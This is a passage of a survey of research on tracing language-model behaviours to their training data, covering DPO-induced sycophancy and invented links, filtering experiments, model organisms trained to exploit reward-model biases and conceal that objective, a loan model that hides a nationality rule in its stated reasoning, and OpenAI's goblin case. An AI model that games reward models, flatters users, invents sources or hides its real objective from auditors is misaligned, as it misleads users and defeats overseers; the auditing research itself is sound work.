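influence ≈ concept direction · (activity on the training answer − activity on the model's own answer)

Replacing the model's own answer with the rejected answer and adjusting for the lengths of the directions turns this into what is essentially Goodfire's score, which can therefore be read as a crude influence function.

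Kowal and colleagues tested these methods on SFT datasets in which half of the examples were harmful or wrong. Concept Influence did best on all four datasets. An even simpler shortcut, which uses only the model's activity on the training answer, took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 seconds for the full method. The shortcuts worked well when the training examples resembled the test questions, as with bad medical advice. They did much worse at finding which flawed solutions to school mathematics problems had made a model malicious, and the fastest one sometimes failed completely. So if a shortcut finds no examples that caused a behaviour, the dataset may still contain some.

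On real data, however, the fastest shortcut did best. SFT on a public set of human-written conversations raised Qwen2 7B's instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its malice score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% of examples that the shortcut ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score, with a malice score of 0.8.

When RLHF uses a separate reward model, tracing takes an extra step because the preference pairs affect the assistant only through that model's scores. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, use the reward model's last layer, where an answer's score is a weighted sum of its features. For each training pair, they subtract the rejected answer's features from the chosen answer's. They then look for pairs near a bad answer whose differences average as closely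 as possible to that answer's features. If the match is exact, the bad answer's score equals the same average of the score gaps in those pairs. They then make the reward model unlearn these pairs and fine-tune the assistant with the corrected scores. However, several sets of pairs can match the same features, so a set that accounts for the score may not have caused it.

### Predicting what DPO will change

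All these methods start from a behaviour that someone has already noticed. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Goodfire, instead start from the dataset and try to predict which behaviours DPO will change before training. They used Dolci, the set of about 260,000 preference pairs that the Allen Institute for AI assembled for OLMo 3, and trained most of their models from Llama 3.1 8B.

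They first gave the base model SFT and trained an SAE on its internal activity. The SFT model then read both answers in every pair. The researchers grouped SAE features that tend to be active together into broader concepts, such as refusals or religious texts. They also sorted the pairs into 512 groups by the concepts that appeared in either answer, ignoring which answer was the chosen one. For each pair and concept, they calculated

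lean = share of the concept's features active only in the chosen answer − share active only in the rejected answer

and then compared each group with the rest of the dataset:

signal = average lean in the group − average lean in all other groups

Suppose ten features make up the concept of refusal. In a typical pair from one group, one of them is active only in the chosen answer and six only in the rejected answer, so the lean is (1 − 6)/10 = −0.5. If the average lean elsewhere is −0.1, subtracting it gives a signal of −0.4, and training on these pairs should make refusals less common for that kind of content. The average is subtracted because chosen answers may be longer throughout the dataset and so activate more features of every kind. As a result, this ranking also tends to miss any other difference that is equally present in all the pairs.

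To check the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues ran DPO and compared the model's answers before and after. The predicted changes in concepts matched the observed ones with an R² of 0.9, where 1 would mean the predictions accounted for all the variation. A second method, applied to particular kinds of prompt, such as questions about physics, reached only 0.58. Many of these kinds each make up around 0.1% of the data, which may be too little to have much effect. The test prompts came from Dolci itself, so predicting changes on unfamiliar prompts could be harder.

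The dataset-wide method correctly predicted that DPO would weaken the model's refusals of harmful requests. The method for particular prompts revealed stranger changes. When users asked for resources on sensitive topics, the DPO model gave many more links than the SFT model, and a manual check found that nearly all were invented. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a shorter account of the same work, describes this as learning the appearance of helpfulness. Measured by the number of links, this is a change in style, but it is a change in substance for someone who needs help and follows a dead link.

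The DPO model also praised users who sent profound-sounding or nonsensical ideas about physics, whereas the SFT model had responded neutrally. Another group of pairs rewarded the model for writing fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and the fish die. The rejected answers were polite refusals, and after DPO the model complied enthusiastically with such requests. Developers would be unlikely to write a test for this behaviour in advance, which is a good reason to examine the data first.

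### Planted goblins and incomplete fixes

Bhalla and colleagues also planted traits so that they would know the cause. One was a habit of mentioning goblins, a reference to the goblins that had turned up in OpenAI's models. They rewrote 5% of the SFT answers to include goblins as metaphors, such as "memory goblins" in an explanation of software. They also replaced 5% of the preference pairs with new ones in which the chosen answer mentioned goblins and the rejected one didn't. The trained model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to a set of standard test questions, most of which had nothing to do with goblins.

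They had to train the trait into the model during SFT as well, because DPO alone would have needed settings that damaged the model's abilities. This agrees with the formula for the optimum, under which DPO only reweights answers that the model already gives.

The researchers then tried four ways of keeping the trait out during DPO:

- Reward shaping subtracts a penalty from the reward, in proportion to how strongly an internal direction for goblins is active.
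- Activation steering pushes the model's activity towards goblins during training, so that the model can fit the chosen answers without learning the habit itself.
- Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to mention goblins to the training prompts and leaves it out afterwards.
- Token filtering removes the words that show the trait from the training signal.

All four methods greatly reduced mentions of goblins. Token filtering worked less well for broader planted traits, such as cheerfulness or overconfidence, which don't depend on particular words. The researchers built the goblin direction from examples made for the purpose, so the experiment is better evidence that they can remove a known trait than that they can find an unknown one.

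The fixes worked less well on behaviours that nobody had planted. Targeting one element of formatting, such as bold type, usually made others, such as tables and emojis, rarer too. For lost refusals, reward shaping fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests in models from 7 to 70 billion parameters, while largely keeping DPO's other benefits. Filtering the data could only stop the model from learning to comply, whereas a stronger penalty could make it more cautious than it had been before.

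For invented links, pseudo-physics and the fan fiction, even the best fix removed only part of the increase, and the improvement was statistically reliable only for the links. After the researchers filtered out the fan fiction pairs, DPO still made the model somewhat more willing to write such stories. They found a much larger group of similar stories in the SFT data, so other pairs that rewarded fan fiction may have strengthened an existing tendency. General sycophancy was also hard to change. The SFT model already scored high on their tests, and DPO changed the score only slightly. Raising the penalty brought it back to about the SFT level but no lower, and very strong penalties harmed the model's other abilities. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that these methods can do little when the preference data contains too little signal about a behaviour.

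### Sycophancy without sycophantic examples

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a large rise in one kind of sycophancy after DPO on the same Dolci pairs. In the test, a model correctly answers a multiple-choice question and the user then objects without naming another answer, for example by asking "Are you sure?" or saying that a textbook disagrees. The sycophantic agreement rate is how often the model abandons its correct answer. The test used 11 objections and 1,000 questions that every model in the study could answer.

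OLMo 3 7B changed its answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% of the time after DPO. The rate was about 33% after the later stage, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, so DPO caused almost all of the rise.

Yet Dolci's preference pairs contain no examples of this behaviour. Only 4% of them are conversations with more than one turn. The researchers found 11 pairs in which a user corrected a fact, and the model didn't give up a right answer in any of them. As rated by a language model, chosen answers agreed with a view expressed by the user slightly less often than rejected ones did (5.9% versus 6.4%). When only one of the two answers endorsed a false premise, it was the chosen one 10.6% of the time. These results don't fit the simplest explanation, that the labels rewarded agreement.

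Blank and colleagues looked instead at the models that had written the answers, which they call teachers. In nearly half of Dolci, Qwen3 32B wrote every chosen answer and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B wrote every rejected one. The idea, known as delta learning, is that a student model can learn from the difference in quality. With such data, the reward that best explains the labels is

reward = log [P(answer from the chosen teacher) / P(answer from the rejected teacher)]

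DPO should then push the student towards anything the first teacher does more often than the second, including habits that no pair displays. For sycophancy, Blank and colleagues approximate this reward by the logarithm of the ratio between the teachers' sycophantic agreement rates. They trained 15 models from the same SFT checkpoint with different pairs of teachers, and this log-ratio accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates (R² = 0.76). Five of the results show the pattern:

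| Teacher for chosen answers (its rate) | Teacher for rejected answers (its rate) | Log-ratio | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B (13.6%) | Qwen3 0.6B (0.6%) | 3.1 | 38.1% |
| Qwen3 4B (6.7%) | Qwen3 0.6B (0.6%) | 2.4 | 28.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (44.9%) | Llama 3.2 1B (24.2%) | 0.6 | 22.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B (24.2%) | Llama 3.1 8B (44.9%) | −0.6 | 5.1% |
| Qwen3 0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3 32B (13.6%) | −3.1 | 0.6% |

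Llama 3.1 8B gives in more than three times as often as Qwen3 32B, but it produced a less sycophantic student because the teacher it was paired with also gives in fairly often. The difference between the paired teachers seems to matter more than how sycophantic the chosen teacher is.

The first and last rows use the same answers with the labels reversed, so the labels must have caused the difference between 38.1% and 0.6%. Reversing them would be a poor remedy, though, because that model's accuracy on the full set of questions fell to 39%, compared with 58% with the original labels. Some of the drop came from the model's habit, picked up from its small teacher, of writing long-winded answers that the scoring cut off before they reached a choice.

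The increase in sycophancy was also limited to objections that don't name an answer. When the user insisted on a particular wrong answer, OLMo 3 7B gave in 97.5% of the time before DPO and 96.7% afterwards. Qwen3 0.6B, which almost never gave in to a general objection, did so 59% of the time when the user named an answer. The student may therefore have learned to revise its answers on request more than to defer to users in general.

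SFT on the chosen answers alone raised OLMo 3 7B's rate to 21%, an increase less than half as large as DPO's. This makes sense if the cause is a difference between teachers, because SFT never uses the rejected answers. Six other methods that learn from both good and bad answers raised the rate at least as much as DPO.

### Why removing 60,000 pairs didn't help

Blank and colleagues applied Goodfire's method to sycophancy. They built a behaviour direction from the model's answers before and after DPO, then ranked Dolci's pairs by their similarity to it. Removing up to 60,000 of these pairs and retraining barely changed the model's sycophancy.

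The method may have chosen the wrong pairs. The test answers were short, often a single letter, and most of the training answers were quite unlike them. Kowal and colleagues found that such shortcuts are weakest when the training and test material differ. But a second method, which scored pairs by how much an instruction to yield to social pressure changed the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, also failed. Training on the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs from the delta-learning part raised sycophancy by less than three percentage points compared with training on 25,000 random pairs. With OLMo 3's own training settings, there was no increase over random pairs.

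Training on random samples is the best evidence that the cause was spread widely. These are the students' rates for different numbers of randomly chosen delta-learning pairs:

| Number of pairs | Sycophantic agreement rate |
|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | 12.5% |
| 10,000 | 14.3% |
| 20,000 | 17.9% |
| 50,000 | 27.3% |
| 75,000 | 31.1% |
| 100,000 | 33.0% |

About 75,000 random pairs were enough to reach the level of the official DPO checkpoint. Dolci has 125,000 delta-learning pairs, so even if all 60,000 removed pairs had been of this kind, 65,000 would have remained. By the figures above, that many random pairs would produce a rate of nearly 30%. Filtering could have worked only if the removed pairs had contributed far more than the rest.

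Changing the source of the answers had a much larger effect. In the Tülu 3 preference data, a pool of models writes the answers and a GPT model judges them. After DPO on this data, Tülu 3 8B's sycophantic agreement rate fell from 11% to 7%. When Blank and colleagues had the two Qwen teachers write new answers to the same prompts, the rate rose to 27%, so the prompts can't explain the difference.

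DPO on Dolci also raised Tülu 3 8B's rate, to 29%. Bhalla and colleagues saw little change in another model that, like Tülu 3 8B, started from Llama 3.1 8B. The two groups probably disagree about Dolci's effect on sycophancy because they used different tests, although the models' SFT data also differed.

### SFT habits that survived filtering

Filtering has had similar trouble with habits from SFT. In a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, Rosser and Lee took a version of OLMo 3 7B from before any official SFT and trained it on about 25,000 of the developers' SFT examples. They chose seven behaviours to trace, including using bold type, presenting both sides, leaning liberal, telling people that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. For each behaviour, they ranked the examples with several methods, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained the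 model.

For every behaviour except refusal, removing the top-ranked examples generally reduced the behaviour no more than removing the same number at random. This was not because the model had too many obvious examples to learn from. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained "valid" together with a word such as "feeling" or "concern", yet removing the top 10% didn't make the model any less likely to tell people their feelings were valid. Deleting all the bold type from the training data also didn't reduce the share of answers that used it.

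The ranking methods worked when the cause was known and distinct. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. A model trained on this mix gave harmful answers on other subjects 18.7% of the time. Removing half of the examples at random lowered this rate to 13.9%. Using a classifier of internal activity to choose which half to remove lowered it to 2.7%, and using a language model to choose lowered it to zero.

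Training on coding problems alone brought back most of the other habits, such as leaning liberal and presenting both sides. It had less effect on using bold type and validating feelings, and it didn't increase refusals. When Rosser and Lee added the examples their methods had linked to refusal, the model began to refuse again.

They offer two explanations. Nearly every example, even a coding problem, could contribute slightly to each habit. Or the model could have learned the habits before SFT as part of an assistant's character, and training on almost any assistant-like answers could bring out the whole character. They lean towards the second explanation because the last phase of OLMo 3's pretraining included instructions and worked reasoning, some of it from the same sources as the SFT data. When they started from a version of the model without that phase, filtering worked somewhat better,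 especially for validating feelings.

This was a small-scale imitation of SFT. Only 49% of the resulting model's answers were usable as an assistant's, compared with 98% for the official SFT model. Some of the apparent rise in a habit may just reflect the model's new ability to stay on topic. When Rosser and Lee compared only usable answers, much of the difference between the starting model and the SFT model disappeared, though not for refusal, bold type or validating feelings. It is unclear why filtering didn't remove the habit of validating feelings, since SFT seems to have taught it.

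### What makes a behaviour traceable

Researchers have traced refusal more successfully than any other behaviour, in OLMo 2's and Dolci's preference pairs and in OLMo 3's SFT data. This is probably because a single example can show it: an answer either helps or declines, and the difference produces a clear internal direction. Requests that call for a refusal are also rare in the rest of the data, so removing a few thousand examples can take away most of what the model had to learn from.

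A habit like OLMo 3's sycophantic agreement has no such examples. If its cause is a difference between two teachers that runs through 125,000 pairs, each pair contributes a tiny amount and none looks suspicious. If the cause were concentrated in 1% of the pairs, removing the top 10% would eliminate it. If it were spread evenly, 90% would remain, and the behaviour might fall by less than a tenth because the effect levels off as the number of pairs grows.

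How well tracing works could therefore depend as much on how developers build the dataset as on the behaviour. OLMo 2's answers came from 20 models, any of which could supply the chosen or the rejected answer, so the pairs did not all share the same difference between teachers. To separate the effect of the dataset from that of the behaviour, researchers could trace lost refusals and sycophantic agreement with the same method in the same model, once with answers from a fixed pair of teachers and once with answers from a mixed pool.

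If pretraining or SFT has already made a behaviour likely, many kinds of later data can bring it out, and an attribution method that examines only the latest stage will miss most of the cause. This may be why the fan fiction persisted after its preference pairs were removed, and why political leanings appeared after training on code.

When filtering fails, experiments may still be able to identify the cause of a behaviour. Blank and colleagues couldn't find a small set of preference pairs responsible for the sycophancy, but they showed what in the data had produced it by reversing the labels and replacing the teachers. They suggest using teachers with similar rates of sycophancy, or having a judge choose answers from a large pool of models. Developers can measure such rates before they generate preference pairs, but only for habits they think to test.

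## Tests on models with a known hidden rule

Nobody has a complete list of the rules that an ordinary model has learned. Researchers can check whether a rule they have found predicts the model's behaviour, but they can't tell how many rules they missed, or whether ten findings are really one rule. If they train a model to follow a rule they chose, as Bhalla and colleagues did with their planted goblins, they can check findings against that rule. They can also make the test blind by giving the model to people who don't know the rule. Researchers call these models "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies used in biology.

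### A model trained to exploit reward models

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known test of this kind, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They first trained a version of Claude Haiku on synthetic documents describing 52 biases in reward models. Real reward models have odd biases too, such as higher scores for triple spaces, but these 52 were fictitious, so ordinary training is unlikely to have taught them. Some examples:

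| Situation | What reward models supposedly favour |
|---|---|
| The user wants a recipe | Chocolate as an ingredient, even where it is clearly out of place |
| The answer contains Python code | Variable names in camelCase, against the language's usual style |
| The answer contains numbers | Needless decimals, as in "July has 31.0 days" |
| The user asks about a health problem | No advice to see a doctor |
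| The user asks about sport | A question about the user's favourite teams |

Marks and colleagues then used SFT and reinforcement learning to train the model to act on these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. They left five of the biases out of this training. The model had read about those five and had never been rewarded for exploiting them, but it still exploited them.

A list of separate habits can't explain the other five, because it would contain only the habits that training had rewarded. The single rule "do whatever reward models score highly", combined with what the model had read, does predict them, but so does a less interesting rule, "behave as the documents describe".

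Another test helps separate the two rules. The model reads several news articles, one of which mentions that reward models prefer, for example, bullet points. It then answers a question about a different article. In the control version, the preference belongs to someone else, such as a mathematician or an academic reviewer. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) report that the gap between following reward models' preferences and following other people's widened by 11 percentage points over training. The effect is modest, but whose preference it was evidently made some difference, as we would expect if the model had learned the general aim.

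### The blind game

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how Anthropic had trained it. Three found the objective, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to reveal the objective, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only prompt the model, without access to its weights or training data. That is probably why it failed, but one team's result isn't enough to separate the effect of limited access from skill or luck.

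Some prompts work because the training in concealment applies mainly to the assistant's own replies. An investigator can have the model write the user's next message instead, or continue a text that discusses "the assistant" in the third person. Sheshadri and colleagues report that in the original study the first method revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of samples and the second in 11.4%. These rates are low, but sampling is cheap. If samples are independent, the chance of at least one revealing answer in 20 attempts is

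1 − (1 − 0.114)^20 ≈ 91%

for the third-person method, and about 21% for the other. Anthropic has since built AI agents to do the investigating, and *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that they too uncovered hidden goals in tests.

### The open replication

In December 2025, Sheshadri and colleagues released a replication based on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, the model on which Kocher and colleagues tried Diff Mining. The researchers trained it on the same documents but used DPO instead of the original SFT and reinforcement learning. For each prompt, they sampled six answers, four of them under instructions to maximise a reward model's score. A language model counted how many of the applicable biases each answer exploited, and the two answers with the highest counts were paired, as the preferred answers, with the two lowest. This training rewarded 46 biases and held out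 five. A final round of DPO targeted another bias on the list, a supposed penalty for admitting that RLHF had distorted a model's behaviour, to teach the model to hide its objective.

The researchers also trained a version with SFT on the high-scoring answers, which isolates what the preference comparison added. DPO made the model exploit both the rewarded and the held-out biases more often. SFT made it exploit the rewarded biases more often, but the held-out ones less often than it had after training on the documents alone.

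Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that imperfect filtering may explain the difference between SFT and DPO. Suppose adding chocolate to recipes was a held-out bias. The filter should have removed every recipe from the training data, but it may have missed a few without chocolate. SFT would then teach the model to leave chocolate out. In DPO, neither the chosen nor the rejected recipe contains chocolate, so comparing them doesn't teach the model to leave it out, but still favours exploiting whatever other biases apply. They didn't test this explanation. If it is right, the difference reflects the filter as much as DPO's tendency to teach general rules.

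The evidence for one general aim is weaker in this model than in the original. In the test with news articles, Llama followed reward models' preferences only slightly more than other people's, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. However, one SAE feature was active both on the documents about reward models and when the model added needless decimals, recommended films, urged users to vote or put a country's population in brackets, which suggests that these habits share a mechanism. But in the original Llama, the feature responds mainly to chemistry and other technical text, and the researchers didn't test whether switching it off would stop the habits.

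The last round of training changed what the model said about itself but not its habits. Before that round, when a user asked why it had given a probability both as a percentage and as odds, the model said that reward models favour this. Afterwards it called the format "simply a way of expressing probabilities that I find helpful". Confessions under automated questioning fell to nearly zero, and the two sampling methods that had worked on Anthropic's model also failed. A model can therefore keep a rule but lose the tendency to report it, so a denial is weak evidence that the rule is absent.

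### A loan officer that never mentions nationality

Models can also fail to mention a rule that nobody trained them to hide. *Do models say what they learn?*, a write-up of preliminary research, describes an experiment with Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. The model read descriptions of loan applicants, reasoned about each one and then recommended approval or rejection. Reinforcement learning rewarded it for approving every Canadian and rejecting every American, with smaller rewards for the correct format. The reward did not depend on what the reasoning said. Because the starting model was already a finished assistant, the experiment isolates the effect of this last stage of training. The reward in this stage came from a fixed rule, not from human preferences.

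After training, 99.5% of the model's recommendations on 2,000 new applications followed the nationality rule, but its stated reasons never included nationality. The word "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9% of responses, compared with 42.8% before training, usually just in a summary of the application. In two applications identical except for nationality, a 65-year-old man spent $1,090 a year more than he earned. This was described as a minor concern when he was Canadian and a sign of financial strain when he was American.

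The model's written reasoning influenced its decision. The researchers took 1,200 responses that didn't mention nationality, kept the reasoning fixed, and switched the applicant's nationality in the prompt. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same. Nationality mostly affected the decision by changing how favourably the model described the applicant's finances, so someone reading a single explanation would see a plausible argument and miss the rule.

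Results were similar for gender. After training, the model mentioned it about 98% of the time, up from 75%, but seldom presented it as a reason. The model regularly gave its rule as a reason only when the rule was based on whether income exceeded expenses, which is a respectable reason for a loan decision. A language model judged whether a response had used an attribute as a reason, which the researchers warn is hard to define.

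Before training, the model apparently never cited nationality as grounds for a loan, so the reward had no such explanations to reinforce. The model tended to cite other attributes more after training if citing them had correlated with correct answers beforehand, and less if it had correlated with wrong ones.

Similar omissions occur in models without a planted rule. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports two unstated preferences on loan applications: the reasoning model QwQ 32B favoured women, and Qwen2.5 32B Instruct favoured formal writing.

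### Models that describe their training correctly

*Tell me about yourself* (Betley, Bao and colleagues, 2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion, that fine-tuned models could describe behaviours their training examples showed but never named. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated three of its experiments on open models in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*. One model learned to choose risky gambles over safe ones, another to write insecure code, and a third to steer a conversation until the user said a particular word. The researchers then asked the models questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?"

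With adjustments to a single layer, the answers matched the training 100% of the time for gambling, 85% for code, and 66% or 56% for the word game, depending on the word.

These results don't necessarily contradict the loan experiment. Bozoukov and colleagues asked directly about a general tendency, often offering the right answer as one of two options, whereas the loan model had to volunteer its rule while justifying a particular decision. Nationality is also an improper reason for refusing a loan, and an assistant's earlier training may discourage it from citing one. This can't be the whole explanation, since writing insecure code is improper too. Asking the loan model directly which nationality it favours would show how much the form of the question matters.

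The training may also affect how well a model can describe itself. Bozoukov and colleagues found that adding one fixed direction to the original model's activations reproduced nearly all of the correct self-descriptions. Fine-tuning may have made "risk" more prominent in everything the model wrote, including its answers about itself. If so, the model could describe itself correctly without examining its own behaviour. A rule that links one word in an application to a decision might not produce such a broad shift.

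*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) shows how closely a model's explanations can follow its training. Its models learned to favour American products, but their training gave different reasons for the rule. When asked why it had recommended an American product, a model trained on assigned rules cited the rule, while a model whose training grounded the rules in values cited benefits to America. Both explanations match the training, but a model could produce them by repeating what it had learned to say.

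### Self-reports without a planted rule

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested self-knowledge in 12 models without planting a hidden rule in them. Each model predicted how often it would, for example, abandon a correct answer under pressure, across many situations. The correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.04 when the model saw only a description of the situation and 0.24 when it saw the exact test questions. Predictions about "capable AI agents in general" correlated with the model's actual rates at 0.28, and other models' predictions about themselves did so at 0.35.

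The models seem to know something about how AI assistants behave, but little about how they themselves differ from other assistants. They also understated harmful behaviour more when asked about themselves. These were subtle differences between situations, whereas planted rules usually produce one strong, unusual tendency, which should be easier for a model to report.

Training can improve the reports. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave about 600 copies of Llama 3.3 70B known behaviours, then trained a single adapter, a small add-on that made each copy describe its own behaviour. They attached it to the replication of Anthropic's model and asked 100 general questions. The model reported 16 of the 52 biases, including one that had been held out of its training, compared with two without the adapter. But it never mentioned trying to maximise a reward model's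 score, the rule that connected the biases.

The adapter also often makes models report behaviours they don't have, usually ones from the adapter's training set. These reports are therefore hypotheses to test against the model's behaviour.

### Are planted rules too easy to find?

Success at finding planted rules may be weak evidence that the same methods would find rules that arise in ordinary training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 models with planted facts or behaviours. They compared each model's internal activity on the first five tokens of unrelated web text before and after training. When they added the average difference to the model's activity, the model wrote text resembling its training data. An AI investigator with this information identified the broad subject of the training for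 91% of the models, compared with 39% for one that could only chat with them. Ordinary chat training left few or no such traces.

Minder and colleagues suspect that a model overfits when every training example is about the same thing. Mixing in ordinary text weakened the traces considerably, even at one part to ten, but it sometimes weakened the planted beliefs too.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) varied the training more widely in *AuditBench*. They planted one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests, in each of 56 models, and trained all of them not to confess. An AI investigator had ten guesses at each model's behaviour. Averaged over the tools it could use, it succeeded 51% of the time with the easiest group, which had learned from documents describing the behaviour, as Anthropic's model had. Its success rate fell to 22% with the hardest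 group, which had learned from examples of the behaviour and had been trained more strictly not to confess.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) ran the most realistic test so far in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in models with about a billion parameters. For some versions of OLMo 2, they worked the quirk into the developers' own preference data and repeated the DPO stage, so the models learned the quirk along with everything else that DPO normally teaches. They also adjusted the training so that nearly all models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

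Even so, the versions differed greatly in how easily researchers could find the quirk. The versions with the quirk in the ordinary DPO data were usually among the hardest for two of the four methods. One of these methods, which uses a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity, identified the quirk 41% of the time on average across the trained models, but only about 11% of the time in these versions. Minder and colleagues' remedy of mixing in unrelated data made the quirks harder to find in some cases and easier in others.

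This largely confirms the objection, at least for small models and harmless quirks. Planted rules are still useful for ruling out methods, since a method that can't find a conspicuous rule is unlikely to find a faint one. But this is less reliable when the model has been trained not to confess its rule. A method that relies on asking the model could then fail on the planted rule and still work on an ordinary habit that the model doesn't hide, such as using bold type.

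Researchers can also measure what ordinary training changed, without planting a rule. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026), Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues measured whether 213 publicly available fine-tuned versions of two assistants had become safer or riskier on harmful requests. They then trained adapters to report the changes. On new models and new kinds of request, their best adapter gave the right direction (safer, riskier or unchanged) 56% of the time for Qwen3 14B and 52% for Gemma 3 12B. Without an adapter, the models were right 22% and 32% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. But always giving the most common answer from the training set would have scored 48% and 51%, so the Gemma adapter had learned almost nothing useful about the direction of change.

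## Case reports: ChatGPT's goblins and GPT-4o's flattery

When a deployed model shows an unintended habit, its developer can check records that outsiders rarely see, such as the scores each reward gave during training and the answers users received. OpenAI has published accounts of two such cases, one in which ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins and one in which it flattered users. In both cases, the model had gone through SFT and then reinforcement learning with several rewards.

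### Goblins in the metaphors

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) begins in November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI started checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few of its metaphors asked colleagues to check those too. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%.

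A rise of 175% means the word "goblin" appeared 2.75 times as often, but OpenAI doesn't give the rate. It could have gone from 4 to 11 answers in a million or from 4 to 11 in a thousand. The timing is good evidence that something about the new model increased the habit, but we can't identify the cause from timing alone because a new release differs from the last one in many ways.

With GPT-5.4 the creatures became more common still, and OpenAI looked at which users were seeing them. ChatGPT lets people choose a personality, which works by adding a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the conversation. The "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". If no response contained more than one mention, the ratio between the two rates is

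(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

So a Nerdy response was about 78 times as likely as any other to contain a goblin. For example, if 300 out of 100,000 responses contained a goblin, 200 of them would be among the 2,500 Nerdy responses, or about one in 12 or 13. The other 100 would be among the remaining 97,500 responses, or one in 975.

OpenAI reasons that an internet fashion would have spread the word more evenly. That is fair, but the system prompt is another obvious explanation. In it, OpenAI instructed the model to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise" mentor and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". A model never rewarded for mentioning goblins might well mention them more under those instructions, and OpenAI accepts that the prompt explains part of the quirkiness. People who choose a nerdy personality may also ask more questions about fantasy games. Giving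 the same prompt to a model trained without the Nerdy reward would have shown how much the instructions alone increased mentions of goblins.

### What the reward scored highly

OpenAI next used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward that OpenAI had created to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

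This is the most direct evidence in the account because it concerns the reward itself. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets there were, but the smallest number that gives 76.2% is 21, with the reward favouring the creature words in 16. If the words had no connection with the reward and the datasets were independent, 16 or more would favour them about 1.3% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Knowing the size of the advantage would be more useful than knowing how many datasets showed one.

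The compared outputs also weren't matched in other respects. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. The goblins may have merely accompanied whatever raised the score, just as hedging can accompany length. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing "goblin" with "bug" in otherwise identical answers and scoring them again. The result would matter for the remedy, because a reward for playfulness that no longer favours goblins could still promote some other whimsical word.

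### How the goblins left the personality

The Nerdy reward applied only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt, but OpenAI found that mentions of goblins rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without that prompt. For example, a rise from 1% to 4% of answers with the prompt would correspond to a rise from about 0.01% to 0.04% without it. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from the personality to the model's ordinary answers.

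The formula for the optimum doesn't predict this. It treats every prompt separately, so a reward that applies only under the Nerdy prompt should leave all other answers unchanged. But a real network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an adjustment that makes "goblin" several times more likely in one context can easily do the same in others if nothing in training opposes it. The parallel rise fits that explanation well, but it would also have appeared if some other reward, active with and without the prompt, slightly favoured goblins. A second training run with only the Nerdy reward removed could have distinguished between these explanations, but OpenAI hasn't published one.

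OpenAI also describes a second route, in which developers reuse answers from reinforcement learning as SFT examples, as they often do. If some of those answers mention goblins, the next model learns to imitate them and produces more, which can then enter the data again. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also appeared suspiciously often, while most mentions of frogs were justified.

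The search confirms that GPT-5.5's training data contained goblins it could imitate, but OpenAI doesn't say how many there were or how many came from earlier models. Finding examples of a habit also doesn't establish that the model needed them to learn it, as Rosser and Lee's experiment with bold type showed. But Bhalla and colleagues planted goblins through both SFT and DPO, which makes the loop more plausible.

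GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, so the personality prompt can't explain the increase. The Nerdy reward and the SFT data are both possible explanations, because GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it is unclear from the account whether the model's own reinforcement learning included the reward.

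### Removing the goblins

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. This tested the effect of the prompt, since retiring a personality doesn't retrain the model. Based on the shares above, moving all Nerdy users to the ordinary settings would have removed about two thirds of the mentions even if the reward had never favoured them.

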